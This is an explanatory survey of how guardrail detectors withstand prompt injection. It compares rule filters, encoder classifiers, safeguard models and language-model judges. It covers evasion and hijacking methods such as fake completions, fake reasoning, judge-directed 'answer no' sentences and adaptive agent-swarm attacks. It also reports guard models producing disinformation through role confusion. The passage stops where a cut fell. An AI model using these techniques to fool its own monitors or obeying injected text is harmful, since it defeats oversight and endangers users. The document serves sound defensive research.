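# Prompt-injection robustness of guardrail detectors that are not language models

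## What guardrails check and what kinds of detector they use

A large language model is a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. Most AI assistants run on one, and many can now read mail, open files and call tools, which are functions such as sending a message or making a payment. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the documents the assistant works on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are commands. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the text that are meant to replace what the user or developer asked for.

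A guardrail is a check outside the protected model that can block, flag or alter the model's inputs, outputs or actions. The detector is the part of the guardrail that decides whether something is hostile. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails for language models, describes the check as a function that takes a prompt, a response or the model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer. To succeed, an attack must therefore get past the detector and still make the model do what the attacker wants.

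### One request through an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. In one version, a user asks for a summary of the ten most recent emails. A retriever fetches them, and a model that also has a tool for sending email summarizes them. One of the ten emails comes from the attacker, who wants the assistant to send a particular message to a particular address.

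The user's request is the first text a detector can inspect. The attacker could not change it in the contest, but on a public chatbot the attacker may be the user and write the entire request.

Guardrails also check retrieved text. An attacker can tamper with it without access to the assistant, and needs only a way to put text where a tool will later fetch it. The contestants controlled only the subject line and body of one email. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) lists other places an attacker could use: a calendar entry, a review on a booking site, a table cell, and an answer on a question-and-answer site.

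The model's output is a third checkpoint. Attackers don't write to it directly, so any hostile content in it has passed through the model, which may have reworded, translated or encoded it.

The last item to check is the tool call, with its name and arguments. In the contest's hardest version, the assistant had to find a profit forecast in another email and put that figure in the outgoing message, so the call combined an address chosen by the attacker with the user's data. A check on the call can trace where each argument came from, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does when it records that a recipient's address came from a file. The tool's result then enters the model's context as retrieved text, so an assistant that makes several calls passes the same checkpoints several times for one request.

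Toolkits differ in which of these points they cover. NeMo Guardrails, according to *guardscope* (2026), offers input moderation, output moderation and execution checks, while LlamaFirewall combines a jailbreak detector, a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. *MAS-Guard* (2026) checks the user's message, the tool result and the proposed tool call separately, and each check has its own input and allow-or-block verdict. Systems also differ in how they respond to a flag. Some remove the suspicious passage and continue, as *AgentSys* (2026) describes, while others drop the whole tool output, or stop and ask a person.

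Most attacks in the contest failed somewhere along this path. In the main phase, participants sent about 371,000 emails. The retriever picked up 362,000 of them and 180,000 escaped detection, but only 7,200 of those made the model call the email tool, and about 3,000 got both the address and the content right, under 1% of the total. Of the 183,000 emails that a detector flagged, 34,000 had triggered the tool, more than four times the rate for unflagged emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which wording that evades a detector tends to be worse at commanding the model.

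### Injection, jailbreaks, and two ways to beat a detector

A prompt injection is direct when the person typing to the assistant writes the instructions, for example to override the developer's instructions. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in a web page, file or tool result. However, in the Google DeepMind technical report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) use "prompt injection" only for instructions that a third party inserts, which excludes direct injections.

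In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, the user is the adversary and tries to get the model to bypass its safety training and produce something harmful. An injected instruction need not ask for anything harmful. "Send this confirmation to this address" is an ordinary request that becomes an attack only because of who wrote it, so a detector that looks for dangerous content has little to detect.

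Detectors inherit this split from their training. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) notes that one widely used injection classifier, version 2 of ProtectAI's detector, explicitly excludes jailbreaks and non-English prompts. Detectors can also catch most jailbreaks but miss injections. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested the same classifier and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. They missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreak prompts, but between 69% and 97% of instructions hidden in documents to encode, translate or otherwise transform the assistant's answer. A good score on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a detector catches injections, and vice versa.

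An attacker can also defeat a detector in two ways, hijacking and evasion, and most arguments about "injection-proof" guardrails depend on the distinction. Hijacking makes a detector follow instructions in the text it is judging, so it works only on detectors that can follow instructions. Evasion gets a detector to score hostile text as harmless without giving it any instructions. It requires only that the detector misclassify some inputs, which every detector with a useful false-alarm rate does.

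A detector that cannot be hijacked can therefore still be evaded. Biswas found that adding a sentence that told the detector the content was safe turned some of a language model's correct verdicts into misses, but never did so for the two classifiers given the same text. Yet those classifiers are among the ones that let through most of the instructions embedded in documents. Susceptibility to hijacking also does not necessarily make a detector weaker overall. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the 25,323 contest emails from the main phase that had triggered the tool, a language model prompted as a judge flagged 99.4% of them, while two versions of Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a closed text classifier, flagged 60% and 68%.

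### Kinds of detector

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by mechanism into rule-based, model-based and language-model-based. Dividing them further by what the detector reads and what it returns helps with questions about injection.

| Detector | Reads | Returns | Can the inspected text give it orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | characters, keywords, patterns | match or no match | no |
| Perplexity score | how predictable the text is to a language model | a number | no |
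| Encoder classifier | the text | a score | no |
| Safeguard model | a prompt, often with the response | a label, often with a category of harm | possibly |
| Language-model judge | the text, plus written instructions on how to judge it | a verdict or the probability of one | yes |
| Activation probe | the protected model's internal activity | a score | no, though the text shapes the activity it reads |
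| Action check | a tool's name and arguments, sometimes their origin | allow or block | only if a language model makes the decision |

Fixed rules are keyword lists and regular expressions, which are formal descriptions of character patterns such as phone numbers. They take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why one fired, but they detect only the patterns that somebody wrote down. Because rules compare characters, designers often normalise the text first, converting it to one standard form.

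Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or word fragment). Some automated attacks append strings of near-gibberish to a request, and these strings have very high perplexity, but readable attacks do not. In the survey's tests, a perplexity filter missed 62% of prompts from the attack that produces such strings and every prompt from the eight other attacks. Wang and colleagues had set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more odd, innocent text.

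An encoder classifier is a small neural network, usually of the BERT family, that scores text rather than generating it. The network converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens, and a final layer reduces these lists to an estimated probability that the text is an attack. ProtectAI's detector and Prompt Guard are both encoder classifiers. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that such guards are known to perform worse under simple evasions and on inputs unlike their training data, a mismatch called distribution shift.

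A safeguard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, the standard example, began as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and classifies prompts and responses using a fixed list of harms. A language-model judge is a general model that is prompted, without special training, to assess whether a text is acceptable. The prompt can include the user's request so that the judge can check whether an instruction fits the task.

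Activation probes are small classifiers that read the internal activity of the protected model. TaskTracker, one of the contest's defences, compares that activity before and after the model processes the emails and looks for signs that the model's task has changed. Probes need access to the model's internals, so anyone who rents a model through an API can't use them. Action checks mostly ignore the wording of documents and look at what the assistant is about to do. CaMeL and FIDES, which Kurakin and colleagues cite, build constraints on actions into the agent's design.

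Commercial products often combine different kinds of detector. *AgentGuardian* (2026) lists LLM Guard and Lakera Guard as combinations of rules and trained detectors, so buyers can seldom infer a product's weaknesses from its name.

The description "not a language model" fits several of these detectors only loosely. Encoder classifiers don't generate text, but they start from networks that learned the statistics of language from large collections of text, as chat models do. Developers then train them further on labelled attacks and harmless inputs. A perplexity filter needs a language model to compute its score, and the one in the survey used a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the fifteen detectors Liu compared, some build on BERT-style encoders, some adapt Qwen3, a family of text-generating models, into classifiers, and one is a 1.5-billion-parameter generative model that returns a class.

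Training labels also make it harder to separate detectors that are language models from those that are not. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a PricewaterhouseCoopers comparison of encoders with language-model judges, trains its encoders on labels chosen by a majority vote of judges. Encoders trained this way are likely to copy some of the judges' mistakes. The term "text classifier" is also ambiguous. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) uses it for systems that include language models and finds that attackers can hijack them.

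The useful test is whether the detector has learned to follow instructions and can still do so. An encoder with a scoring layer has not learned to. Words can raise or lower its score, which is enough to evade it, but it cannot follow a command. A generative model trained to follow instructions may still follow them when its operator reads only one number from it, such as the probability that its next word is "yes". Liu and Biswas both score their judges this way, and Biswas's judge was the one that the added sentence manipulated.

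In an early check on hijacking, Wang and colleagues tested the language-model guardrails in their survey on 203 injections from a public dataset. No injection made a guardrail produce irrelevant output instead of doing its task, but the guardrails were only modestly good at flagging them. This is mild reassurance at most, because nobody had tuned the injections against a particular guardrail.

### Measuring a detector

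Most detectors return a score, and an operator picks the threshold at which the guardrail acts. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks flagged at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

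A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a fixed threshold. Biswas's judge reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the document-borne instructions described above. It still missed 80.5% of them when its threshold was set in advance on simpler attacks, as it would be in a deployed system. The judge scored most attacks higher than most harmless documents, but nearly all of these scores were below the threshold.

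How many alarms are real depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 attacks and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, which makes 999 false alarms. Of its 1,089 alarms, about one in twelve is real. In general, if attacks make up a share *b* of the traffic, the share of alarms that are real is

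TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of flagged inputs that are attacks only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. Accuracy is useless for judging the example detector, which is right about 99.0% of inputs, because a detector that never flags anything would be right about 99.9%.

This is why Liu reports how many attacks each detector catches at a threshold that allows 1% false positives, and why false alarms on an agent's ordinary traffic matter more than they seem to. One flagged tool output can stop a whole task, and a task has several such outputs. In Liu's replay of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, a classifier called PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs and would have blocked 59.8% of tasks. It gave the highest possible score to a routine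 notice that a password had been updated. Across all the detectors, the false-positive rate on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. A related fault is over-defence, where a detector flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Biswas measured this with harmless prompts containing such words, and ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of them.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal set by the test. It measures the detector and the model together, so a low rate may be due to the model rather than the detector. In the survey's tests, nine jailbreak methods succeeded against an unguarded Llama 3 model 23.7% of the time on average. Adding the first version of Prompt Guard lowered the rate to 16.3%, although Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of the attacks; the model itself refused many of those. On a set of harmful requests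 in Bengali, Prompt Guard let through all of them, and the success rate was 4.4%, the same as with no guardrail.

The survey's other results don't support a simple ranking. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict, had the lowest average attack success rate at 13.5%, but it also used the most memory and added some of the longest delays. One version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of the harmless but toxic-looking prompts in a test set. X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, had success rates between 64% and 97% whichever guardrail was in place. These are all jailbreak results and apply only partly to injections.

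Success rates also depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. Contest teams that eventually got past the text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and those that got past the judge needed 506, with wide variation between teams. An attacker who keeps revising the attack in response to the defence, which is called an adaptive attack, can therefore be almost certain to succeed eventually, even when each attempt is unlikely to work.

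### What training the model leaves open

None of these detectors would be needed for injection if models ignored injected instructions, and by late 2026 some tests suggested that models were close to doing so. Kurakin and colleagues note that the fixed attacks in older benchmarks no longer work on leading models, and that attacks from a large human red-teaming contest succeed less than 1% of the time when transferred to recent Gemini models.

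Their report of November 2026 tests whether that robustness holds against a stronger attacker. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user's task and the last tool result contains text that the attacker controls. The attacker's goal is an unrelated and usually harmless tool call, such as logging a set of health readings during a tutoring booking. When the goal is harmless, a refusal shows that the model resisted the injection and did not merely recognise a crime. The attacker consists of sixteen AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposes injected text, sees how close the target came to making the desired call, and shares notes and its best attempts with the others. Each scenario allows up to 320 attempts.

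The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, was attacked by another copy of itself and withstood the full budget in 66% of scenarios and the first 150 attempts in 87%. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the full budget in 10% of scenarios, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in 1% each. The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. When weaker Gemini Flash models ran the swarm, Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario, so testing with last year's attacker would have made the problem look solved.

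Kurakin and colleagues ran these tests on the Gemini models with safety classifiers and all outside defences against injection switched off, so the results don't measure how much a detector would have added. In one small side experiment with the outside defences on, a version of the swarm driven by GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as customers receive it and broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries each. That is too few scenarios and too short a search to establish how much the defences help. The swarm also received a graded score after each attempt, which most real attackers would not get.

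Even with those allowances, a model that a persistent attacker can compromise in a third of scenarios should not be trusted with a mailbox or a bank account without other safeguards. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should include further layers around the model as well as hardening the model itself. It is less clear whether detectors make good layers, because they face the same persistent attacker, who can also use prompt injection against a detector that is itself a language model.

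## How text can steer a guardrail that is a language model

A language-model judge has four parts: its instructions, the text under inspection, the model's verdict, and ordinary code that turns the verdict into "allow" or "block". The attacker writes only the text under inspection. But the model reads that text together with its instructions, so the attacker can influence the verdict and sometimes whether the code receives one.

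### The parts of a judge

*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, includes a typical set of judging instructions. They give the model the role of a safety guardrail and list its inputs: the user's original task, the actions the agent proposes, and the current state of the screen. They then list seven grounds for blocking, such as deleting data without clear permission or sending data outside the scope of the task, and three conditions for allowing. The last lines require an answer in the JSON data format, with labelled fields for whether the judge approves the plan and whether the plan is unsafe.

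Many judges grade the quality of answers rather than their safety, but their prompts have much the same structure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, compared the prompts of nine widely used judges and found six recurring components: a role, an instruction to score or compare, a request that the judge write its own answer first, a list of criteria, a request for an explanation, and a format for the verdict. All nine prompts included the instruction to score or compare, but only five listed criteria and two required an explanation.

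Before each check, software pastes the inspected text into the prompt, and the model receives the result as one sequence of tokens. It then generates its verdict one token at a time. If *s* stands for the instructions and *x* for the inspected text, the probability of the next token *v* is

P(*v* | *s*, *x*, verdict so far).

The model computes this probability from *s* and *x* by the same process, so words in either can raise or lower it. Designers can put tags around the inspected text, and training can teach a model to give more weight to the instructions outside the tags, but nothing enforces this learned tendency. In *OSGuard*'s setting, untrusted words can reach the judge through a web page visible on the screen, or through the agent's plan if the page has already influenced the agent. One of the seven grounds for blocking is that the plan follows suspicious instructions, so the judge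 has to recognise such instructions without following them.

A guardrail's error rates depend partly on the code that reads its verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safeguard models with a parser that accepted yes-or-no answers, tagged scores and "safe" or "unsafe" labels, and otherwise searched for keywords. Some replies matched none of these. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, which leaves about 38% without a usable verdict. Treating a missing verdict as "allow" lets half of the harmful prompts through. Treating it as "block" lets only one in eight through, but raises the share of harmless prompts blocked from 26% to 34%.

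### Three ways to move a verdict

The simplest attack is to address the judge directly in the inspected text. The attacker may pose as the operator, tell the judge to disregard its criteria, or state the verdict it should give. This is hijacking in the strict sense. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls these instruction attacks and notes that injection filters can recognise them by their command words. An attacker can also have an algorithm choose the words. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver as the first attack on judges to do so, by searching for text that makes the desired verdict more probable. JudgeDeceiver's developers tested three detection methods against it, two of them based on perplexity, and the methods missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks.

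Other attacks misrepresent the facts to the judge instead of giving it orders. The text may present harmful content as already reviewed, as part of an authorised security test, or as material for a compliance report. The judge then applies its criteria correctly to a false description. Text that imitates the judge's own work more closely can be even more effective. A "fake completion" makes the evaluation look finished, and "fake reasoning" supplies an analysis that favours the attacker. A language model continues the text it has read, so a passage that looks like a favourable assessment makes a favourable verdict more likely.

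Framing of this kind is closer to evasion than to hijacking, and searching for command words won't find it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests checking whether several models reach the same verdict instead. It also describes an attack that combines the two approaches by giving relevant context, then a pattern that interrupts the evaluation, then an injected instruction. The attacks it tested succeeded between 25% and 46% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models. Some effective additions have no persuasive meaning. The survey describes an attack that gets the protected model to put emojis in its answer. The emojis change how the judge's software splits words into tokens, which can make a harmful answer seem less harmful.

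In role confusion, the guard answers the request it should have labelled. Young found this in two of the ten safeguard models. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 8B did it in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Their replies included disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. Young's untested explanation is that both models began as general assistants and that some prompts revive the earlier behaviour because the safety training was too shallow. The rates are approximate because Young used software to pick out long, conversational replies and checked only a sample by hand.

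Young considers role confusion worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful material. That is true if an application displays or stores the guard's raw output, but in most designs only the parser reads it, and the result is a missing verdict. Restricting the model's output to a fixed set of labels would prevent the long answers, but the inspected text could still affect the label.

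### How often the attacks work, and what reduces them

Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a test framework that compares 15 attacks and 8 defences on eight tasks, including translation, summarising, programming and mathematics. Each item has a good reference answer and a deliberately poor one, which a small language model wrote and people checked. The attack modifies the poor answer. When the judge scores one answer at a time, the attack succeeds if the score rises by more than any real change in quality would justify. When the judge compares two answers, the attack succeeds if the judge does not choose the reference.

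Eight of the attacks use fixed templates. Six of these insert text: a plain instruction, an instruction set off by special characters, an order to ignore the context, a fake completion, fake reasoning, and a combination of these. The other two delete the answer or repeat it many times. The remaining seven search for effective wording, using the judge's replies, its output probabilities, or a substitute model whose internals the attacker can read.

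The combined template was the strongest attack on all four judges in the main translation test, succeeding 94.6% of the time in scoring and 51.1% in comparisons. The scoring figure includes any unearned increase, so it overstates how often a poor answer would pass a fixed threshold. The comparison figure is more worrying than it looks, because a judge choosing at random would fail about as often. Fake reasoning was the next best template. Attacks transferred from a substitute model did badly, lowering the quality-adjusted score on average, although Li and colleagues gave every search a fixed budget.

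In RobustJudge, judges' comparisons were most vulnerable to attack where quality is partly a matter of opinion. Averaged over three attacks, judges failed 74.0% of the time on summaries of computer code but only about 30% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Deciding whether a text is hostile is probably more like judging a code summary than checking logic or facts, but RobustJudge did not test safety verdicts, so its failure rates don't transfer directly to guardrails.

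Stronger models were not reliably safer. Across seven attacks, GPT-5 raised the score undeservedly 82.8% of the time, but the average increase was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did so 92.1% of the time, with an average increase of 0.26, and the template that orders the judge to ignore its context raised scores by 0.86. In a guardrail, a shift of 0.86 would reverse almost any verdict, but one of 0.12 would change only verdicts already close to the threshold.

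The defences were tested only on translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with no defence. For the first three defences in the table, "harmless use kept" means the share of harmless inputs accepted. For the other five, it means how well the defence preserved the judge's normal scores.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks still succeeding | Harmless use kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | rejects text that a model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
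| Windowed perplexity filter | applies the same test to short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector | asks a model whether the text is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenisation | splits the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | marks where the untrusted text starts and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | repeats the judging task after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |
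| Added instructions | reinforces the judging instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | separates instructions from text with a fixed format and filters reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

Delimiters, repeated tasks and added instructions are all meant to help the model tell trusted words from untrusted ones within a single prompt, but none reduced the attack success rate. StruQ, measured against a different baseline, lowered the rate by 6.5 percentage points, but results varied by more than that between translation directions. The original StruQ also retrains the model, which this adaptation did not do.

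The four defences that reduced attacks also did a lot of damage. The language-model detector struck the best balance between the two, but it rejected a third of harmless answers, which would make it unusable on most live traffic. It is also another judge reading the same hostile text. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that none of the attackers knew which defence they faced. An attack adapted to the defence would probably leave even less protection.

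Changing the judging instructions had a larger effect than most of these additions, but the effect varied unpredictably between models. A prompt that resists attack on one model therefore needs to be tested again on another. With a fake completion, Mistral-7B failed 37.5% of comparisons under a short, plain prompt and 96.3% under a more detailed one called Arena-Hard. Llama 3.1 8B had no failures under Arena-Hard but failed 73.3% of comparisons under a prompt from Google. Li and colleagues then searched for a better prompt by changing one component at a time. The prompt they found cut Mistral's failures on fake completions to 14.2%. But on OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used for the search, the average failure rate over three attacks rose from 2.1% with the Arena-Hard prompt they had started from to 6.1% with the new one.

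Li and colleagues also tested a commercial judge, Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge. Template attacks and a search guided by the judge's scores achieved little on the one flawed answer they examined. Adding long, irrelevant text to the end of that answer moved the overall score between roughly 4 and 8 out of 10, though the flawed part was unchanged. One example can't establish how common this is, but it shows that a judge can fail without receiving any instruction.

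### Safeguard models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Fine-tuning a model only to label text may not solve the problem, because Young's test suggests that much of the apparent skill of such models depends on familiar material. Young tested ten models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, Allen AI and the open-source community on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Most of the new prompts put a harmful aim in a plausible professional setting, such as a business or research request.

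Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Allen AI's WildGuard fell from 87.1% on the public prompts to 41.5% on the new ones. Across all ten models, the error rate was 96.8% on requests framed as business matters and between 9% and 28% on categories from the JailbreakBench benchmark.

These accuracy figures make some of the declines look larger than they were. At least 500 of the public prompts were ordinary conversation, which a permissive model gets right by allowing everything, but only 10 of the new prompts were harmless. Young also gives each model's accuracy on harmful prompts alone, which allows a rough correction. Qwen3Guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones, so its decline is real. Llama Guard 3 8B appears to have flagged about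 a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so its reported 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

Young suggests that models may have seen the public prompts during training, but the study can't separate this from ordinary distribution shift. The new prompts were also written to exploit expected weaknesses, and only 28 were in the business category. Most of the new prompts are requests for harmful help rather than instructions hidden in documents, so the results concern jailbreaks more than prompt injection. The results still give an operator good reason to test a safeguard model on private examples before relying on its published score.

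Larger models were not always more accurate either. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma was right more often than the 9-billion version (62.4% against 54.7%), though its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven wordings of the judging prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across the same prompts, which shows that a model can be stable when its instructions change and still fail when the attacks change.

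### Using hijacking as the alarm

Known-answer detectors use language models' tendency to follow injected instructions as a signal. The guardrail gives the detector model a secret string and an instruction to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, then adds the suspect text. If the secret string is missing from the reply, something in the text has presumably diverted the model, and the guardrail flags the text.

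Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, write the rule as follows. Let *k* be the secret key, *d* the instruction to repeat it, *x* the suspect text and *g* the detector model. The detector flags *x* if

*k* ∉ *g*(*d* ‖ *x*),

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The attacker may know the model and the wording of *d*, but not the randomly chosen key.

An ordinary model sometimes repeats the key despite an injection, and sometimes fails to repeat it when the text is harmless. DataSentinel therefore fine-tunes the detector to be more vulnerable to injection. In each training round, an algorithm searches for hostile text that makes the protected model do the attacker's task while the detector still repeats the key. DataSentinel then trains the detector to omit the key when it reads such text and to repeat it when the text is clean. Three rounds took about three hours on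 one graphics processor.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 texts contaminated by nine known attacks, across seven ordinary language tasks such as spam detection and summarising. It missed at most 7% of attacks in any setting and flagged at most 1% of clean texts. Without the special training, known-answer detection missed up to 21% of texts contaminated by the strongest attack and flagged up to 10% of clean texts. Asking the same base model, Mistral-7B, whether a text contained injected instructions was useless because it flagged 89% to 100% of clean texts.

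DataSentinel missed at most 6% of injections from three adaptive attacks in most settings, but it missed 87% when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). In that case the attacker doesn't need to introduce a new task and can just add words that make a negative review look positive. Those words usually don't stop the detector from repeating its key.

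DataSentinel failed a stronger test even when the two tasks differed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used an attack-writing model that improved with feedback. Its attacks aimed to make a model assigned sentiment analysis detect spam instead, and the reverse. They bypassed DataSentinel in every case, and the protected model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy on both tasks, about as well as with no defence. The successful attacks redefined the assigned task instead of ordering the model to abandon it.

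The method has this weakness because the detector and the protected model receive the suspect text after different instructions. The attacker needs text that changes how the protected model classifies a message but doesn't stop the detector from repeating a string, and these two aims are compatible. More vulnerable detectors make such text harder to find, but they can't rule it out. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) similarly concludes, from a formal analysis of known-answer detection, that the flaw is structural and that neither fine-tuning nor training on attacks easily removes it.

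### The case for judges

Judges remain popular because they can use context that simpler detectors lack. A judge can check an instruction against the user's request, follow a conversation over several turns, and apply a new policy as soon as someone rewrites its prompt. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes one such judge, which screens messages to public-service chatbots in Singapore.

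Their judge has to fill in a fixed form. It first identifies the core request behind any fictional, academic or technical framing, then gives a draft category and a level of harm. Next it writes a short criticism of its draft. Finally, it gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The software converts the verdict and confidence into one of six scores from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently an attack). Operators can choose their own threshold. The reported tests use 0.5, where the confidence level makes no difference to the result.

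The test set contained 770 harmless messages from real chatbot traffic, including commands that resemble attacks, and 159 attacks that a language model had refined against the chatbots. Le and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) with the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

With GPT-5.1 as the judge, precision was 97.7%, the true-positive rate was 78.6% and F1 was 0.87, with a delay of about four seconds per message. The version in live use runs on a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and had a precision of 82.1%, a true-positive rate of 86.8% and an F1 of 0.84, with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The best specialised safeguard model in the comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard, had an F1 of 0.80, and two encoder classifiers had F1 scores of 0.23 and 0.35.

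The form itself seems to help, since every model that Le and colleagues tried scored higher with it than with the prompt from OpenAI's guardrails library, which asks directly for a verdict and a confidence score. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case. Combining judges added little. The best group of three reached 0.90, and every group of four scored lower than its best three members did together.

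Precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer than the 17% in this test set. The published rates imply that GPT-5.1 raised about 3 false alarms on the 770 harmless messages and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite about 30. If one message in a thousand were an attack, roughly one in six of GPT-5.1's alarms would be real, compared with one in 46 of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's. The estimate for GPT-5.1 is especially uncertain because it rests on only about three false alarms.

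The judge's policy also affects what counts as an attack. The Singapore judge treats a question about how phishing works as an attack but allows one about how to recognise phishing emails, because the second contains defensive wording. Young's examples of new attacks include a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The Singapore policy would probably allow that question. An attacker who learns that a judge checks for defensive wording can add it to a prompt.

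The larger gap in this evidence is that the attacks were refined to fool the chatbots, not the judge. They test whether a judge recognises manipulation aimed at another model, so a judge could score well and still be easily fooled by text that addresses it directly. In the email contest, where attackers did have to get past a judge, successful teams needed several times as many submissions as they did against the text classifier. The extra submissions are a real obstacle for a person typing by hand, but a much smaller one for a program that can write and test its own attempts.

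## The same attack on a language-model judge and on a classifier

Two studies from June 2026 each tested judges and classifiers on the same attacks, and in both the classifiers resisted text that fooled the judges. These results support classifiers less than they appear to, because in one study the classifiers resisted by reacting to suspicious wording, which also makes them miss many real injections. In the other study, the classifier was itself a language model.

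### An instruction addressed to the detector

Biswas compared three detectors on 210 attacks, each an instruction at the end of an email or a table. Sixty inserted scams or misinformation, and 150 told the assistant to encode, translate or otherwise transform its answer. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Its score was the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the input contained a prompt injection. The other two detectors were encoder classifiers: version 2 of ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters). Biswas set each detector's threshold at the score that about 1% of harmless standalone prompts exceeded.

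Every detector scored each attack twice, once unchanged and once with a short addition. The addition told the classifier that the content was verified as safe and that it should answer no.

| Detector | Mean score, before and after | Attacks missed, before and after | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.049, 0.017 | 70.8%, 80.9% | 31 | 10 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.029, 0.353 | 55.7%, 4.3% | 0 | 108 |
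| ProtectAI v2 | 0.176, 0.666 | 68.1%, 18.6% | 0 | 104 |

These rates imply that the judge had caught 61 attacks before the addition and missed about half of those after it. Biswas concludes that the judge partly obeyed the text it was judging. Both encoders still caught every attack they had caught before, and each caught over a hundred more.

Biswas does not count the encoders' improvement as robustness. The addition contains many commands and other wording common in attacks, so a classifier that reacts to the form of a text gives it a higher score. An attacker who expects an encoder can leave the addition out, and the encoders then miss 56% and 68% of the attacks, as before.

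A second experiment supports this explanation. Biswas gave the encoders the same instructions alone and inside documents. ProtectAI's mean score for harmless-sounding instructions fell from 0.523 alone to 0.070 inside a document, although placing them in a document is what makes them indirect injections. Prompt Guard's scores for these instructions were near zero in both cases (0.001 and 0.005), and somewhat higher when the wording was harmful (0.105 and 0.072). Length did not explain ProtectAI's drop, since the score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction and 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding.

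The padding result also points to a missing control in the paired test. If a coherent document lowers ProtectAI's score, any sentence that doesn't belong in the document might raise it again, even if that sentence contains no commands. Biswas did not append a neutral sentence to check. The test also did not add the judge-directed sentence to harmless documents, so the encoders may have flagged that sentence rather than the attack before it.

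### What a paired flip measures

Comparing a detector's verdicts on the same attack with and without an addition gives a flip rate:

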